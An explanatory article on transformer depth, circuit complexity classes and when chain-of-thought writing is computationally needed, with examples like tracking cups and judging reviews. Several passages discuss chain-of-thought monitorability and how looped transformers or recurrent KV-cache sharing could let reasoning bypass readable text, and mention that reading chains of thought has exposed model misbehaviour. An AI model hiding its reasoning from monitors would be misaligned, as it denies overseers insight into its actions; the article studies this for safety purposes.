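# When transformers need chain of thought and when they do not, for computation and for evaluative judgment

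## What a transformer computes before and after it writes a token

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes in a sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Nearly all of today's leading language models are transformers. They produce text one small piece, or token, at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Many models now write a long stretch of working, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. Often the model could have reached the same answer without it, but sometimes the chain of thought is necessary, because the network has a fixed number of layers and can compute only a limited number of steps that depend on one another before it produces the next token.

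Suppose a ball sits under one of five cups, someone makes twenty swaps ("cups 2 and 5, cups 1 and 2", and so on), and the model has to name the cup that hides the ball at the end. The effect of each swap depends on where the previous one left the ball. Now suppose the model has to judge whether a product review is favourable: "The battery died within a week, but they replaced it the same day and the new one is superb." The review contains three or four clues, and a reader can weigh them side by side.

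### From text to the next token

The input to a transformer is a string of tokens, which are pieces of text often shorter than a word. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the network part by part. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) by adding a vector for the token itself to a vector for its position in the sequence. A stack of layers then updates all these vectors, and each layer has two parts.

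Attention moves information between positions. The layer computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. It scores position j for position i by taking the dot product of i's query and j's key and dividing by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to one, and position i receives the weighted sum of the values. In models that generate text, a mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so those positions get zero weight. Several of these computations, called attention "heads", run in parallel. The feed-forward part (often "MLP" in the literature) then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, sets the negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by another matrix.

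Neither part overwrites the vector it started from. Each adds its result to it:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it as a shared communication channel, since whatever one component adds is available to every later component. For example, something that layer 3 adds can still be available at layer 30.

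After the final layer, the network uses the vector at the last position to give every token in its vocabulary a probability. The software then picks one token, a step called sampling. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that everything before this step is deterministic, so the randomness in a model's answers comes from sampling. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, ending in one new token.

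### Which way information can move

A transformer's computation can be pictured as a grid with one column for each token and one row for each layer. Layer ℓ at a given position reads only the outputs of layer ℓ−1, at that position and at earlier ones. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) includes this rule in its formal definition of a decoding step. Information therefore moves up one row at a time, either within its column or to any column on the right. For example, layer 12 at position 50 cannot use what layer 12 computed at position 49, because both are computed at the same stage. A longer prompt makes the grid wider but not taller.

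Results from the upper layers can return to the lower layers only through a written token. The token sampled at the top of one column enters at the bottom of the next and can go through every layer again. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue from this that any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps has to pass through the written text somewhere. Each token passes on little information, since one choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits, whereas the vector at the top of the stack contains thousands of numbers.

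In the cups example, the obvious method is to apply one swap after another. Each update needs the result of the one before, so twenty swaps take at least twenty layers. Even this might fit into one forward pass, since Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* puts current frontier models at probably around 100 layers. There is also a shortcut. Two neighbouring swaps can be combined into a single rearrangement of the cups without knowing where the ball is. All the neighbouring pairs can be combined at the same time, so twenty swaps shrink to ten rearrangements, then five, three, two and one, in five rounds. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length can do this general kind of state tracking. The impossibility results concern a fixed number of layers and inputs that keep getting longer. Whether training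 finds weights that carry out the shortcut is a separate question.

Later columns read the text and also results computed in earlier columns. No column depends on anything to its right, so columns 1 to 100 do not change when the model produces token 101. Instead of recomputing them, the software keeps each layer's keys and values for those positions in a store called the KV cache. The new column reads from this cache by attention at every layer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) notes that attention heads can recover information many layers after the network wrote it at an earlier position. If layer 20 has computed, at the word "superb", that the praise is for the replacement battery, a later column can read that from layer 21 onwards without the model having written it as text. The same route could in principle carry an assessment of the product.

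The cache has two limits. First, it is determined by the tokens and the model's weights, so running the same text through the same model rebuilds it, apart from rounding differences. It stores computed results but adds no information beyond what the text and weights supply. Second, under the layer rule, a result from layer 20 can enter a later column only at layer 21 or above, so a thousand cached columns do not add up to a chain of steps a thousand times as long. For a model that reasons in ordinary text, *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts the hidden depth of an entire run as the depth of one forward pass.

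The rule holds for ordinary transformers but not for all newer designs. A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers more than once. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* describes a small open model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, that runs 22 layers twice, for 44 layer applications. Because each pass has its own cache entries, this amounts to a taller grid, and information still only moves up and to the right. Latent-reasoning models do send information back down, by feeding the final hidden vector to the bottom of the stack in place of a token. Reusing cache slots can also move information down. MBaert's *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (2026) considers a looped model that makes ten passes per token but has cache slots for only five. The sixth pass overwrites what the first one stored, so the first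 pass at the next token reads sixth-pass results, and information moves down the stack without passing through text.

This became a matter of debate in September 2026. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, Kahn (2026) reported for Fortune that OpenAI had used looping in part of its new model, GPT-6 Astra. Kahn also reported OpenAI researchers' reply that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Raschka thinks the looping is highly likely but considers it unconfirmed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of Astra's computation graph is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. MBaert objects that Pachocki didn't specify whether he was measuring one token or a whole run, and nobody outside the company can check without the architecture.

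### Chain of thought and reasoning models

A chain of thought consists of intermediate tokens that a model writes before its answer and can read back while producing it. Writing a step into the token sequence this way is called externalizing it. Merrill and Sabharwal trace the method to work from 2021 and 2022 on "scratchpads" and chain-of-thought prompting, and suggest thinking of each intermediate token as a kind of recurrent state. In the cups example, the model writes "ball under 5" after the first swap. The next column receives that fact at its bottom layer, so the model only has to find the second swap, apply it, and write the new position. Continuing this way replaces one deep computation with twenty shallow ones. In finite-state machine notation, each new state is q_i = δ(q_{i−1}, σ_i), where σ_i is the i-th swap and δ is the rule for applying it.

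At first people got chains of thought by asking for them in the prompt. Developers now train models to produce them, using reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer. Korbak and colleagues stress that this training rewards the final answer and does not directly supervise the working. It reinforces whatever working tends to lead to right answers. The working is therefore useful on the whole, but the model may not have needed it on any particular question.

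Many products let a user run the same model in an instant mode, with few or no reasoning tokens, or in a thinking mode with them on. *Beyond Training* (2026), a catalogue of the controls that AI vendors offer, lists an Anthropic setting under which the model, instead of the user, decides for each request when to think and how much. It also lists what OpenAI gives developers, which is summaries of the reasoning and a count of the reasoning tokens, but not the tokens themselves.

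### Four meanings of "need"

"The model needs chain of thought" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Saying that a model needs chain of thought can mean that it could not compute the answer otherwise. This is a claim about a specific computation on a specific architecture, for instance that no transformer with a given number of layers can track a ball through arbitrarily many swaps among five cups without chain of thought. A proof can establish such a claim, under assumptions. A failed test is much weaker evidence, because a model that misplaces the ball when it answers without chain of thought may have enough layers but never have learned to use them for this task.

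Needing chain of thought (CoT) can also mean that the model is more accurate when it writes. The evidence for this is a comparison of scores with reasoning on and off. If instant mode finds the ball 70 times in 100 and thinking mode finds it 99 times, CoT is well worth having, though the model did not require it in most cases.

A model may also write out its reasoning because training has made it a habit. In thinking mode, for example, it may produce three paragraphs about a one-line rave review. Korbak and colleagues likewise distinguish the necessity to think out loud from the propensity to do so. They say it is unclear how much each contributed in the cases where reading the CoT has exposed bad behaviour. The distinction matters for anyone monitoring these systems, because another round of training can remove a habit but not a limit of the architecture.

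Finally, readers may need an explanation. A shop that removes a review as hostile owes the reviewer a reason, even if the model classified the review easily. The model could write that reason after the verdict and serve the reviewer just as well. When a vendor shows only a summary of the model's reasoning, the reader sees different text from what the model worked from.

### Stances, grounds and verdicts

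The same questions arise when the output is a value judgment. An evaluative stance is a model's assessment of something as good or bad, right or wrong, better or worse. The model may write the stance down, or the stance may be present only in the activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. The grounds are the facts, predictions and principles the stance depends on. The verdict is the stance as stated in the answer, such as "permissible" or "A is better than B".

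For the battery review, the verdict is "favourable". Its grounds include the first battery's failure, the company's replacing it within a day, and some principle about how far good service makes up for a bad product. This is an easy case because the model is mostly reporting someone else's attitude. If it is asked whether the company deserves the praise, it has to take a stance of its own. The grounds and the verdict can also take very different amounts of work. "It is better to pick the cup with the ball" is a trivial preference, but the model has to follow all twenty swaps to know which cup that is.

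A stance differs from confidence in a fact. Confidence is the probability a model assigns to a claim, such as 90 per cent that the ball is under cup 4. A stance is a judgment for or against something, and its direction and strength can both vary independently of confidence. A model may be certain that a review is mildly favourable, or only suspect that it is savage. Researchers who find a signal inside a network that rises with "favourable" therefore have to check that it is not a signal of confidence.

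Researchers look for such signals mainly with two tools, linear probes and steering. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that a property may correspond to a direction in the shared residual stream, and both tools exploit this. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as "this review is favourable", from a model's activations. If it succeeds on new examples, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form, though the model may not use it. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations during a forward pass, such as the direction that separates favourable reviews from hostile ones. If the model's verdicts then shift, that direction has some causal influence on what the model writes.

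A probe can succeed by detecting information that was already in the input, rather than anything the network computed. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained a tiny looped transformer of 2.3 million parameters on a task whose input leaked information about the reward, and put probes at every depth of the loop. The probes scored an AUROC of 1.0, where guessing gets 0.5. But probes on the model from before reinforcement learning also scored 1.0, as did probes on the input embeddings alone, before any layer had run. Similarly, a probe that finds "favourable" halfway up a network may only be detecting the word "superb" in the input.

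## What a fixed number of layers cannot compute

A network can follow twenty swaps in five rounds by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs. A thousand swaps would take ten rounds and a million would take twenty, so this method eventually needs more layers than any given network has. A quicker method that nobody has thought of might exist. To rule that out, researchers have to show that no setting of the weights would let a network with a fixed number of layers follow any number of swaps. They usually try to show this by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, which computer scientists have studied for decades.

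### Circuits and complexity classes

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that turns input bits into an output bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate flips its single input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on each other's outputs can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation takes with unlimited parallelism.

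Each circuit accepts inputs of a single length, so theorists use a family of circuits, one for each input length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n. They usually also require that a simple program can produce each circuit from n, so that nobody can build answers into the wiring. In the circuit classes below, size is polynomial, meaning it stays below some fixed power of n such as n³. Depth either stays constant or grows with log n, the number of times you halve n to reach 1 (about 20 when n is a million).

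A complexity class is the set of problems that circuits or programs can solve within given limits. The following five come up repeatedly in work on transformers.

| Class | What it allows | A problem in the class |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth, with AND, OR and NOT gates that take any number of inputs | Does the word "refund" appear anywhere in a review? |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates | Did more than half of the reviewers recommend the product? |
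| NC1 | Depth proportional to log n, with gates that take at most two inputs | Is a long nested formula like "(A and B) or not C" true for given values of A, B and C? |
| L | A program whose memory grows only with log n | Is there a way through a maze? |
| P | A program whose running time is polynomial in n | What does a given circuit output on a given input? |

Each class contains all the classes above it in the table. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that majority is provably outside AC0, so TC0 is strictly larger than AC0. Nobody has proved that NC1, L or even P contains a problem outside TC0, although most theorists believe they do.

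### Why a forward pass falls in TC0

The standard argument replaces each part of a transformer layer with a small circuit and then joins the circuits. It assumes every number in the network has roughly log n bits, which is enough to represent a position in the prompt or an attention weight as small as 1/n.

The feed-forward part is easy to replace because it works on one position at a time. If the vector at a position has a fixed number of entries, each with about log n bits, it has c·log n bits in total for some constant c, and therefore only 2^(c·log n) = n^c possible values. A circuit of polynomial size can therefore contain a complete lookup table for the feed-forward part, using only two or three levels of gates. A lookup table also works for the attention score between two positions, which depends on only two vectors.

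Attention also has to add up weighted values from as many as n positions, and a lookup table for this would be far too large. AND, OR and NOT gates can't do the addition in constant depth either, because a circuit that adds n bits can also tell whether most of them are 1, which these gates can't do in constant depth. Majority gates can do the addition. With some constant inputs added, a majority gate can test whether at least k of its inputs are 1, for any k, so a row of n such gates, one for each k, counts the ones in a single step. To add n numbers, the circuit counts the ones in each binary column and then combines the column totals.

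Each layer therefore becomes a circuit of constant depth. If that depth were 15, a 28-layer network would become a circuit of depth 420, whether the prompt had ten tokens or ten million. A longer prompt only adds gates at each level, so the whole forward pass lies in TC0.

Running the model a few more times doesn't change this. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that any procedure with a constant number of forward passes, and shallow processing between them, is still a constant-depth circuit of this kind.

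The bound depends on the assumed precision. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, it shrinks to AC0 if the number of bits stays constant while the prompt grows. Rounding helps explain why. A format with three significant binary digits can store 8 and 10 but not 9, so 8 + 1 rounds back to 8, and adding ones never gets past 8. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026) find in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* that fixed-precision models with no information about token positions can check whether a text contains exactly five a's, but not whether it contains more a's than b's. A real model with 16-bit numbers is strictly constant-precision, although 16 bits are still enough to number 65,536 positions.

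The limit also depends on the type of attention and the precision of the numbers. In "unique hard attention", each position reads only the highest-scoring position. Transformers of this type stay within AC0 even if their numbers are fractions of unlimited precision. Transformers with ordinary softmax attention and about log n bits of precision stay within TC0. Numbers with infinitely many digits could push a transformer beyond TC0, but no computer can store them.

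### What TC0 contains

TC0 includes many problems besides counting and majority votes, such as weighted sums, sorting, checking whether brackets match, and multiplying and dividing large integers. A person doing long multiplication on paper works step by step, but a circuit can compute all the partial products at the same time and then add them in constant depth using majority gates.

In theory, transformers can also use this power. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with log n bits of precision can solve every problem in TC0 if their vectors can grow polynomially with the length of the input. The battery review from earlier is an easy case. Once the lower layers pick out the clues, a weighted sum and a threshold can turn them into "favourable" or "unfavourable", and a review with ten times as many clues needs no more depth.

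### Problems that seem to need more depth

The best-known hard case is the cups game with no limit on the number of swaps. In the theorists' version, the input is a list of permutations (rearrangements) of five objects, and the task is to find the permutation that results from applying them all in order. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that this problem is NC1-complete, which implies that it belongs to NC1 and that a TC0 circuit for it would give TC0 circuits for everything else in NC1.

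Barrington's proof uses permutations to compute logic. A rearrangement of the cups, a, stands for "A is true", and leaving the cups alone stands for "A is false". Another rearrangement, b, does the same for a statement B. Performing a, then b, then undoing a, then undoing b computes "A and B". If A is false, both steps involving a leave the cups alone, so b is followed directly by its own undoing and nothing changes. The same happens if B is false. If both are true, the cups end up rearranged, provided that a and b were chosen so that their order matters.

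Each of the four steps can itself be a four-step sequence, so the method also handles formulas nested inside formulas. Every level of nesting makes the list four times as long, so log n levels still give a list of polynomial length. With five cups, one can always choose rearrangements that leave something usable for the next level. The method stops working after a few levels if there are four cups or fewer, and TC0 circuits can then follow any number of swaps.

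If TC0 and NC1 are different classes, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow five cups through arbitrarily many swaps. But this is a claim about the worst case. A shallow circuit might fail on only a few lists of swaps, and few users would then notice the limit. He and colleagues therefore define the "ceiling" of a task as the best accuracy that shallow circuits can reach on randomly drawn inputs. They use the 60 even permutations of five objects (those that an even number of swaps can produce), so a random guess is right one time in 60. Drawing on a 2013 result by Miles and Viola, they put the ceiling at this guessing rate once the lists are long enough. This result must also assume that TC0 and NC1 differ, because proving it without that assumption would settle the open question of whether they do.

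"Long enough" depends on the size and depth of the circuit, and the theorem doesn't give a number for any particular model. Experiments can find one for small models. He and colleagues trained transformers, most with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 elements. Without written steps, the models tracked the five-object permutations accurately up to a certain length, and then their accuracy fell towards chance. Models with more layers stayed accurate on longer lists.

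Graph connectivity is another hard case. The task is to decide, from a list of links between points, whether a route exists from one point to another. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) study a version in which the starting point s connects to exactly one of two candidates, t1 and t2, so guessing is right half the time. If L contains problems outside TC0, as they assume, then a transformer of bounded depth and limited precision that can write only a constant number of tokens does hardly better than guessing on large graphs. Sampling the model many times and taking a majority vote doesn't help, even if the number of samples grows polynomially with the size of the graph. TC0 circuits can run all the samples in parallel and count the votes, so the combined procedure is still in TC0.

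Circuit evaluation is probably harder still. The task is to find a circuit's output, given a description of the circuit and the values of its input bits. The obvious method works through the gates in order, and the longest path through the circuit can be nearly as long as the description. The problem is P-complete, so if it is in TC0, then so is every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

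All of these limits depend on unproved conjectures, but some are safer than others. The limit on permutations requires TC0 ≠ NC1, the one on connectivity requires that TC0 doesn't contain all of L, and the one on circuit evaluation requires only TC0 ≠ P. Because the classes are nested, TC0 ≠ NC1 would imply both of the other conjectures. Discovering that a fixed-depth transformer can evaluate circuits would be much more surprising than discovering that it can solve the cups game.

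A proof of any of them seems a long way off. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) point out in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* that the best lower bounds for depth-d circuits with majority-type gates apply only to circuits with about n^(1+c^(−d)) wires, where c is a constant greater than 1. For deep circuits, that is barely more than n. Simulating a single attention layer takes at least on the order of n² wires, so these bounds don't prove limits on even small transformers.

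### A bound that needs no conjecture

Chen and colleagues get around this obstacle by using two limits on text-generating transformers that general circuits don't have. A position can't read anything to its right, and it can receive only roughly 2·H·d·p bits of information at each layer, where H is the number of attention heads, d is the number of entries in each head's vectors, and p is the number of bits per entry.

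Their task, L-step sequential function composition, is a chain of lookups. The prompt contains a series of tables and then a query. The model looks up an entry in one table, and the result, combined with part of the query, determines where to look in the next:

i_(ℓ+1) = z_(ℓ+1)(w_ℓ, i_ℓ)

Here i_ℓ is the result so far, w_ℓ is the relevant part of the query, and z_(ℓ+1) is the next table. The prompt lists the tables in reverse order, so the table used last, which is by far the largest, comes first. When the network processes that table, it has no access to the query or the tables for the earlier steps, so it can't determine which entry will matter. It also can't pass on the whole table, because that is far more information than later positions can receive.

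The proof follows information through the network one layer at a time. It starts with all possible contents of the tables and repeatedly narrows them down to a large set whose members all produce exactly the same messages to later positions. After L layers, the final position still can't tell apart some versions of the last table that require different answers, so the network must get at least one of them wrong.

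The theorem states that a transformer with L layers cannot solve the L-step task whenever

H·d·p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where n is the length of the prompt and L is at most about log log n. One more layer makes a big difference. L + 1 layers can solve the same task with a small network, whose size grows only as a power of log n, and so can a single layer that writes out the L intermediate results. Transformers in which every position can read in both directions need only about log L layers, since they can combine tables with one another before they know the query.

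This shows without any unproved assumption that depth limits what a forward pass can do. The trouble is the exponent. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, works out what the theorem implies for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with 28 layers, 28 heads per layer, 128 entries per head and 16-bit numbers:

H·d·p = 28 × 128 × 16 = 57,344

Solving the inequality for n gives the shortest prompt at which the guarantee applies:

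n* = (H·d·p)^(2^(4L)) = 57,344^(2^112) ≈ 10^(10^34.4)

This number has about 2.5 × 10^34 digits. The benchmark prompts that Kurtulush used have a few hundred to a few thousand tokens. Adding layers raises the threshold further, to about 10^(10^77.8) tokens for a 64-layer model. Even with a single layer of the same width as Qwen's, the formula gives a threshold of around 10^76 tokens. The calculation also slightly understates the threshold. The theorem assumes that p is at least log n, but 16 bits is less than log n beyond 65,536 tokens, and a larger p would raise the threshold.

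The bound therefore never applies to a real prompt, so we can't use it to predict whether a 28-layer model will succeed at 28 lookups in a prompt of ordinary length. Kurtulush accepts this and treats the theorem as a reason to suspect that lack of depth also causes failures at practical lengths. That is a separate claim, which has to be tested on real models.

Chen and colleagues are more confident about the connection, and present their theorem as a theoretical justification for earlier experiments in which transformers struggled with multi-digit multiplication and logic puzzles, and did worse as the number of steps increased. The theorem can't explain those results directly, because the prompts would have to be much longer for it to apply. Multiplication is an especially awkward example because it lies in TC0.

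### What extra layers make possible

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* approaches the problem from the other side and asks how many layers are enough for an input of a given length. The paper covers every problem that a finite-state machine can solve, meaning a device that reads its input once and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The cups game is an example, with one state for each place the ball could be. For any such problem, a transformer with

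4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers can handle inputs of length n, where the brackets mean rounding up. Doubling the input therefore costs four more layers. Twenty swaps need 25 layers, and 100 layers are enough for more than eight million swaps. (The paper's introduction claims 107 symbols for a 32-layer model, which by this formula would take 33 layers.) A looped model can do the same with a fixed set of weights, by repeating a block of eight layers about log n times.

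Connectivity also becomes possible, through repeated doubling. Suppose the network has computed, for every pair of points, whether a route of at most four links joins them. A route of at most eight links from i to j exists if, for some point k, routes of at most four links run from i to k and from k to j. So each round doubles the length of the routes the network can detect. For a graph with n points, this takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, or 32 layers for 100 points. The construction uses n³ blank padding tokens to keep track of all the combinations of i, k and j, or a million tokens for 100 points. It also needs some attention heads that read in both directions, which ordinary text generators don't have.

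These constructions show that suitable weights exist. The paper's experiments tested whether training can find them, using the same 60 permutations of five objects that He and colleagues later tested. Each model trained on 100 million sequences of length up to 1,024. One group of models had 6 to 24 layers and a fixed width of 512. The other had 6 layers and widths from 128 to 1,024. For each depth and width, the researchers took the best of several training runs and recorded the last position in the sequence at which accuracy was still at least 95 per cent.

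The number of layers needed, d, closely followed d = 4.8·log₂ n − 15.8, where n is the sequence length. Each doubling of the length required 4.8 more layers, compared with four in the theoretical construction. Increasing the width helped far less. According to the fitted lines, a 6-layer model of width 512 can handle up to about 23 permutations. Doubling the width adds only about seven, whereas increasing the depth to 24 layers raises the limit to roughly 300. This fits the theory, since a network of fixed depth stays in TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with the input length.

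So a model can learn the shortcut, at least when it is trained only on this problem. A general language model is trained on far fewer examples of it, and may fail on problems much shorter than its layers could handle. But even the 6-layer models trained on this problem handled twenty permutations in a single pass, so a short game of cups doesn't by itself require written steps.

If NC is smaller than P, as most theorists believe, even a transformer whose depth grew as a fixed power of log n could not evaluate arbitrary circuits. NC is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with depth at most a fixed power of log n. Under the same assumption, the transformer also could not decide whether an arbitrary set of simple if-then rules (Horn clauses) is consistent, because that problem is P-complete too.

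## What written steps add

A transformer with only a few layers can evaluate any circuit, however deep, if it writes down each gate's output as it goes. Each written result goes back in at the first layer, so a model that writes t tokens can make about t passes in sequence, each using the results of earlier ones.

### Five swaps written out

Suppose five cups hold five different balls, A to E, and the model has to say where every ball ends up after five swaps. It can write the whole arrangement after each swap:

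| Swap | Arrangement, from cup 1 to cup 5 |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| cups 2 and 5 | A E C D B |
| cups 1 and 2 | E A C D B |
| cups 3 and 5 | E A B D C |
| cups 1 and 4 | D A B E C |
| cups 2 and 3 | D B A E C |

Each line depends only on the line above it and the next swap. For the fourth swap, the model reads E A B D C, finds "cups 1 and 4" in the prompt, and exchanges the first and fourth letters. Five balls have 120 possible arrangements and five cups allow 10 possible swaps, so a table of 1,200 entries covers every possible step. A single feed-forward part can hold that table, and the five-hundredth swap needs no more layers than the first.

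The model also has to keep its place in the list of swaps. Merrill and Sabharwal show how attention can do this even without position vectors. If a head spreads its attention evenly over m tokens, and only a marker at the start has the value 1, the head returns 1/m, so the network can tell how many tokens it has looked at. It can number the swaps in the prompt this way, and also the lines it has written. Another head then looks for the swap whose number matches. To compare two numbers q and r, the network turns each into a vector of length one, and the dot product of the two vectors is

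(q·r + 1) / √((q² + 1)(r² + 1))

This score equals 1 if q = r and is smaller otherwise, but often only slightly. It is 0.997 for 3 and 4, and 0.999999995 for 100 and 101, which 16-bit arithmetic would round to 1. The proof therefore works only if numerical precision increases with the length of the text and attention heads select the highest score even when another is almost equal. A trained model may well keep track of its place in some other way.

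### Results by number of steps

Merrill and Sabharwal measure the power of written steps against a Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer. It has a head that moves along a tape of cells, reading and writing one symbol at a time. TIME(t) is the set of yes-or-no problems that such a machine can solve in about t steps, and SPACE(s) is the set it can solve using about s cells. If CoT(t) is the set that some transformer can solve by writing t tokens, then for inputs of length n:

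TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²), up to logarithmic factors

So a transformer that writes t tokens can do at least as much as a Turing machine running for t steps. The time limit holds because the model makes n + t passes, each comparing one position with at most n + t others. The space limit holds because a machine simulating the transformer has to keep only the written tokens between passes. Each pass needs only about log n more cells, which the machine can reuse.

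A chain whose length grows only with log n adds very little. Merrill and Sabharwal place transformers with such chains within L, and they had found no concrete problem that chains this short would help solve. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove a tighter limit, which is TC0 for transformers with about log n bits of precision and AC0 for those with constant precision. Suppose a model tracks a ball under five cups and writes its position ten times. There are 5^10 possible chains, or just under ten million. A circuit can test all of them in parallel, checking whether each token is the one the model would have written after the tokens before it, and then take the answer from the only chain that passes. If the number of steps grows with log n, the number of possible chains stays polynomial, so the circuit can still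 test them all without extra depth.

With about n steps, transformers can recognize every regular language, meaning any set of strings that a finite-state machine can tell apart from all others. The model writes the machine's state after each input symbol, as in the cups example, which takes n + 1 steps. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can't recognize every regular language in one pass unless TC0 equals NC1. Because of the space limit, linear chains can recognize only context-sensitive languages, a much larger class that machines can recognize with memory no larger than their input. The time limit probably also excludes some context-free languages, a simpler class that roughly describes the grammars of most programming languages. Linear chains can't recognize every context-free language unless all of them can be parsed in about n² steps, and the best known algorithms take about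 n^2.37.

If the chain of thought can grow as any fixed power of the prompt length n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, including circuit evaluation and checking whether Horn clauses are consistent. An ordinary depth-first search can determine whether a route exists from one point to another in a graph with one-way links in about n² steps. But for a prompt of 10,000 tokens, n² is 100 million tokens, and Merrill and Sabharwal think polynomially long chains are probably impractical for large models.

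The upper limits hold for log-precision transformers in general, but the constructions need some assumptions. Attention must be "saturated", meaning each head divides its weight equally among the positions with the highest score and ignores the rest. The constructions must also be able to apply layer normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard size, to a chosen part of the vector. The Turing machine construction also requires that no position can attend to itself. Later work has removed some of these conditions. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 proof by Jiang and colleagues that transformers with ordinary softmax attention can simulate any Turing machine if the chain can be any length.

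### Simulating a Turing machine

A Turing machine overwrites its tape, but a language model can't change a token it has written. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore have the model record each change by writing the machine's new state, the symbol the machine wrote, and the direction it moved. The model works out what it needs from this history instead of writing out the tape.

To simulate the next step, the network adds up all the moves so far to get the head's current position. It then finds the most recent step when the head was at that position and reads which symbol the machine wrote there. If the head has never been there before, the cell still contains its original symbol. Suppose the head starts at cell 0, writes X and moves right, writes Y and moves right, then writes Z and moves left. The moves add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the head is at cell 1. It was last there on the second step, so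 the cell contains Y.

Attention averages rather than sums, so the network gets the position divided by the number of tokens. The matching method from the cups example cancels this division. A feed-forward part then looks up the machine's rule for its current state and the symbol Y, and the model writes the next record. Each step uses the same few layers, however long the history is.

### Simulating a circuit

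Li and colleagues prove a similar result for circuits. A transformer with a fixed number of layers, constant precision and vectors of only about log n entries can simulate any circuit with T gates by writing T tokens, for any T that is polynomial in n. Each token is the output of one gate. The vector for each position stores the type of the next gate and the locations of its two inputs, so attention can fetch the two values and a feed-forward part can combine them. For example, in a circuit that computes "B and not A", with A false and B true, the model first writes 1 for "not A" and then 1 for the whole formula. The circuit's depth doesn't matter, because every gate's output goes back to the first layer.

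In this construction, each input length has its own transformer, with the circuit built into its position vectors. The theorem therefore covers more than P, including some problems that no single program can solve. It is less informative about a language model, which has to handle every length with the same weights.

Li and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on four tasks. One was addition with remainders, which TC0 circuits can do. The others were composing permutations of five objects, evaluating circuits, and repeatedly squaring a number, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a prime. The models had a width of 512, eight attention heads, and varying numbers of layers. Training ran for up to a million updates, each on 64 new examples.

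Some models learned to give only the answer, and others to write a chain before the answer. Chains also give a model more to learn from, because they show the intermediate results. So a third group had to predict those results at positions within the problem, but could not read them back. If chains helped only by providing extra information in training, this group should have done as well as the models that wrote them.

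On the three serial tasks, the models that wrote a chain did best, and their lead was largest when the network had few layers. On permutations, models without a chain mostly scored about 20 per cent, the same as picking a number from 1 to 5 at random. On repeated squaring, a single layer was enough with a chain. Li and colleagues counted a chain as correct only if the model predicted every token in it. On addition with remainders, shallow models could do well without a chain at moderate lengths, though a chain still helped on long inputs.

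The comparison is good evidence that reading results back helps beyond seeing them in training. It doesn't show that the models without chains had too few layers. The six-layer models in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* learned to combine about twenty permutations in one pass, though after training on 100 million sequences, compared with at most 64 million here.

### How long the chain has to be

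Writing one line per swap is enough, but a shorter chain might also work. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang et al., 2025) proves that for some problems the chain has to grow in proportion to the length of the input. The proofs don't rely on any unproved conjecture, but they apply to transformers with unique hard attention, where each head reads only the highest-scoring position. The simplest example is parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. A model can write the running parity after each bit, which takes n steps for n bits, and no chain can be shorter by more than a constant factor.

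To compute the parity of n bits, a fixed-size transformer whose heads each read one position at a time needs a chain of thought whose length grows at least in proportion to n. Each head's output can still depend on every bit, because all the bits help determine which position it reads. For example, a single head can check whether n bits are all 1s by searching for a 0. The proof therefore fixes some of the bits so that the heads attend to them. After that, each vector in the network depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c doesn't grow with n. In a network with L layers and H heads per layer, fixing about c·H·L·T more bits is then enough to determine all T tokens of the chain, including the answer. If T grew more slowly than n, most of the bits would still be free. Flipping any one of them would change the parity but not the network's answer, so the network would be wrong on some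 inputs.

The same method gives bounds proportional to n for the median of n numbers and for the middle digit of the product of two n-digit numbers. The chain for deciding whether a route exists in a graph must grow with the length of the list of links. Amiri and colleagues also found chains that nearly match these bounds. Multiplication takes about n·log n steps with a method based on the Fourier transform, compared with about n² for the method taught in schools.

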